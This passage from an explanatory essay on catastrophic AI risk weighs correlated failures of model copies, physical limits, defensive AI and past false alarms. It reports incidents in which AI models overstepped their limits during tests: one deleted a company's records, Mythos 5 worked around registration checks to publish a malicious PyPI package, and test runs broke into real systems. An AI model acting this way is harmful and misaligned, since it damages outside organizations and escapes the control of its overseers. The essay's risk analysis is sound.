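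An AI can lack these restraints without aiming for destruction. A model trying to complete a test has no stake in what happens to the victim. The Opus 4.7 case shows this on a small scale, since deleting a company's records was not the purpose of the exercise.

Copies of a model can also fail together, like computers that depend on one supplier. If 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, and the same flaw would trigger all of them, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they all cause harm at once. Responders who could deal with one harmful copy might not be able to deal with 1,000.

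The incidents only partly support this argument. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between copies. It classed the behavior as a more severe form of the recklessness it had already seen. An AI also needs electricity, working computers and people to maintain them, so one that planned ahead would have a reason to keep civilization running until it could do without people. A reckless system would be less likely to act on that reason.

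### Physical limits, defensive AI and false alarms

Causing a catastrophe usually requires doing something in the physical world, which is slow and hard to do through a computer. In biology, someone has to obtain materials and carry out procedures that often fail. Even Mythos 5 ran into a small version of this problem. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, a phone number to get the address, and money to get the number, and it couldn't find any money. But it found a free email provider that didn't ask for a number. An obstacle like this gives defenders time, but it stops an attacker only if every other route is closed. Physical limits do little against attacks that need only software.

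Another reply is that defenders will have equally strong AI. The British government is already using AI to search its own networks, where a pilot found hundreds of possible security problems. It has also set aside £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* explains how AI can make systems harder to break into and improve threat detection. This argument is good for well-run organizations but weaker for the many firms that install patches late. And if most defenders use the same few models, they will share the same blind spots.

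Attackers and defenders may not be evenly matched even if they have equal tools. According to a commentary published by the British defense institute RUSI, the advantage is likely to shift to areas where people still add something, such as insider attacks and cyberattacks on physical equipment. These are less common than ordinary hacking, but they can do damage that is hard to reverse. AI companies also doubt that defenders will keep up automatically. According to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026), the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 people who signed an open letter in August urging companies to strengthen their defenses while they still can.

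Skeptics can also point to a long record of false alarms. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first head, told Computer Weekly that there had been "a lot of hype in the past" about increasing catastrophe. In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more numerous and more harmful within two years. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still couldn't tell whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, partly because better detection can also make attacks look more common. The agency reported its marked rise that autumn, so its prediction may have been right but too early.

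False alarms justify lowering one's estimate, but not to zero. Even if ten similar warnings about new weapons had all proved false, up to about 26 percent of such warnings could still come true, by the same 95 percent test used earlier for quiet years. Some warnings also look false because people acted on them. Martin himself now worries most about powerful cyber tools becoming available to new attackers.

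### What has been measured

| | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Designed viruses | AI can design a working virus that infects bacteria | Whether it could design one that causes a pandemic |
| Hacking ability | Two models solved AISI's hardest test | How much damage that ability could do |
| Attempts | AI-assisted attacks have risen since September 2026 | How many of the new attackers want destruction |
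| Unintended attacks | Seven test runs broke into real systems | How bad the worst such run could be |

The estimates of ability and attempts will keep improving, because companies and governments can repeat tests and count attacks. Worst-case damage is harder to estimate, because nobody can run a trial of a pandemic and the damage in the test incidents came from models that were looking for one hidden piece of information.

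Even an enormous number of harmless runs does not rule out a serious risk. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models at work and found nothing else as severe. By the bound used earlier, no catastrophes in 481 million runs is compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 160 million. The true rate is probably far lower, since most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to do great harm. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about runs where the model has such an opportunity.

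Researchers can also measure the delay between an attack and the response to it. PyPI removed the malicious package in about an hour. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July dates from April, and the affected organizations first heard about the break-ins from Anthropic on July 27. Those break-ins weren't growing, but a three-month delay would be disastrous in an attack whose harm grew over time.
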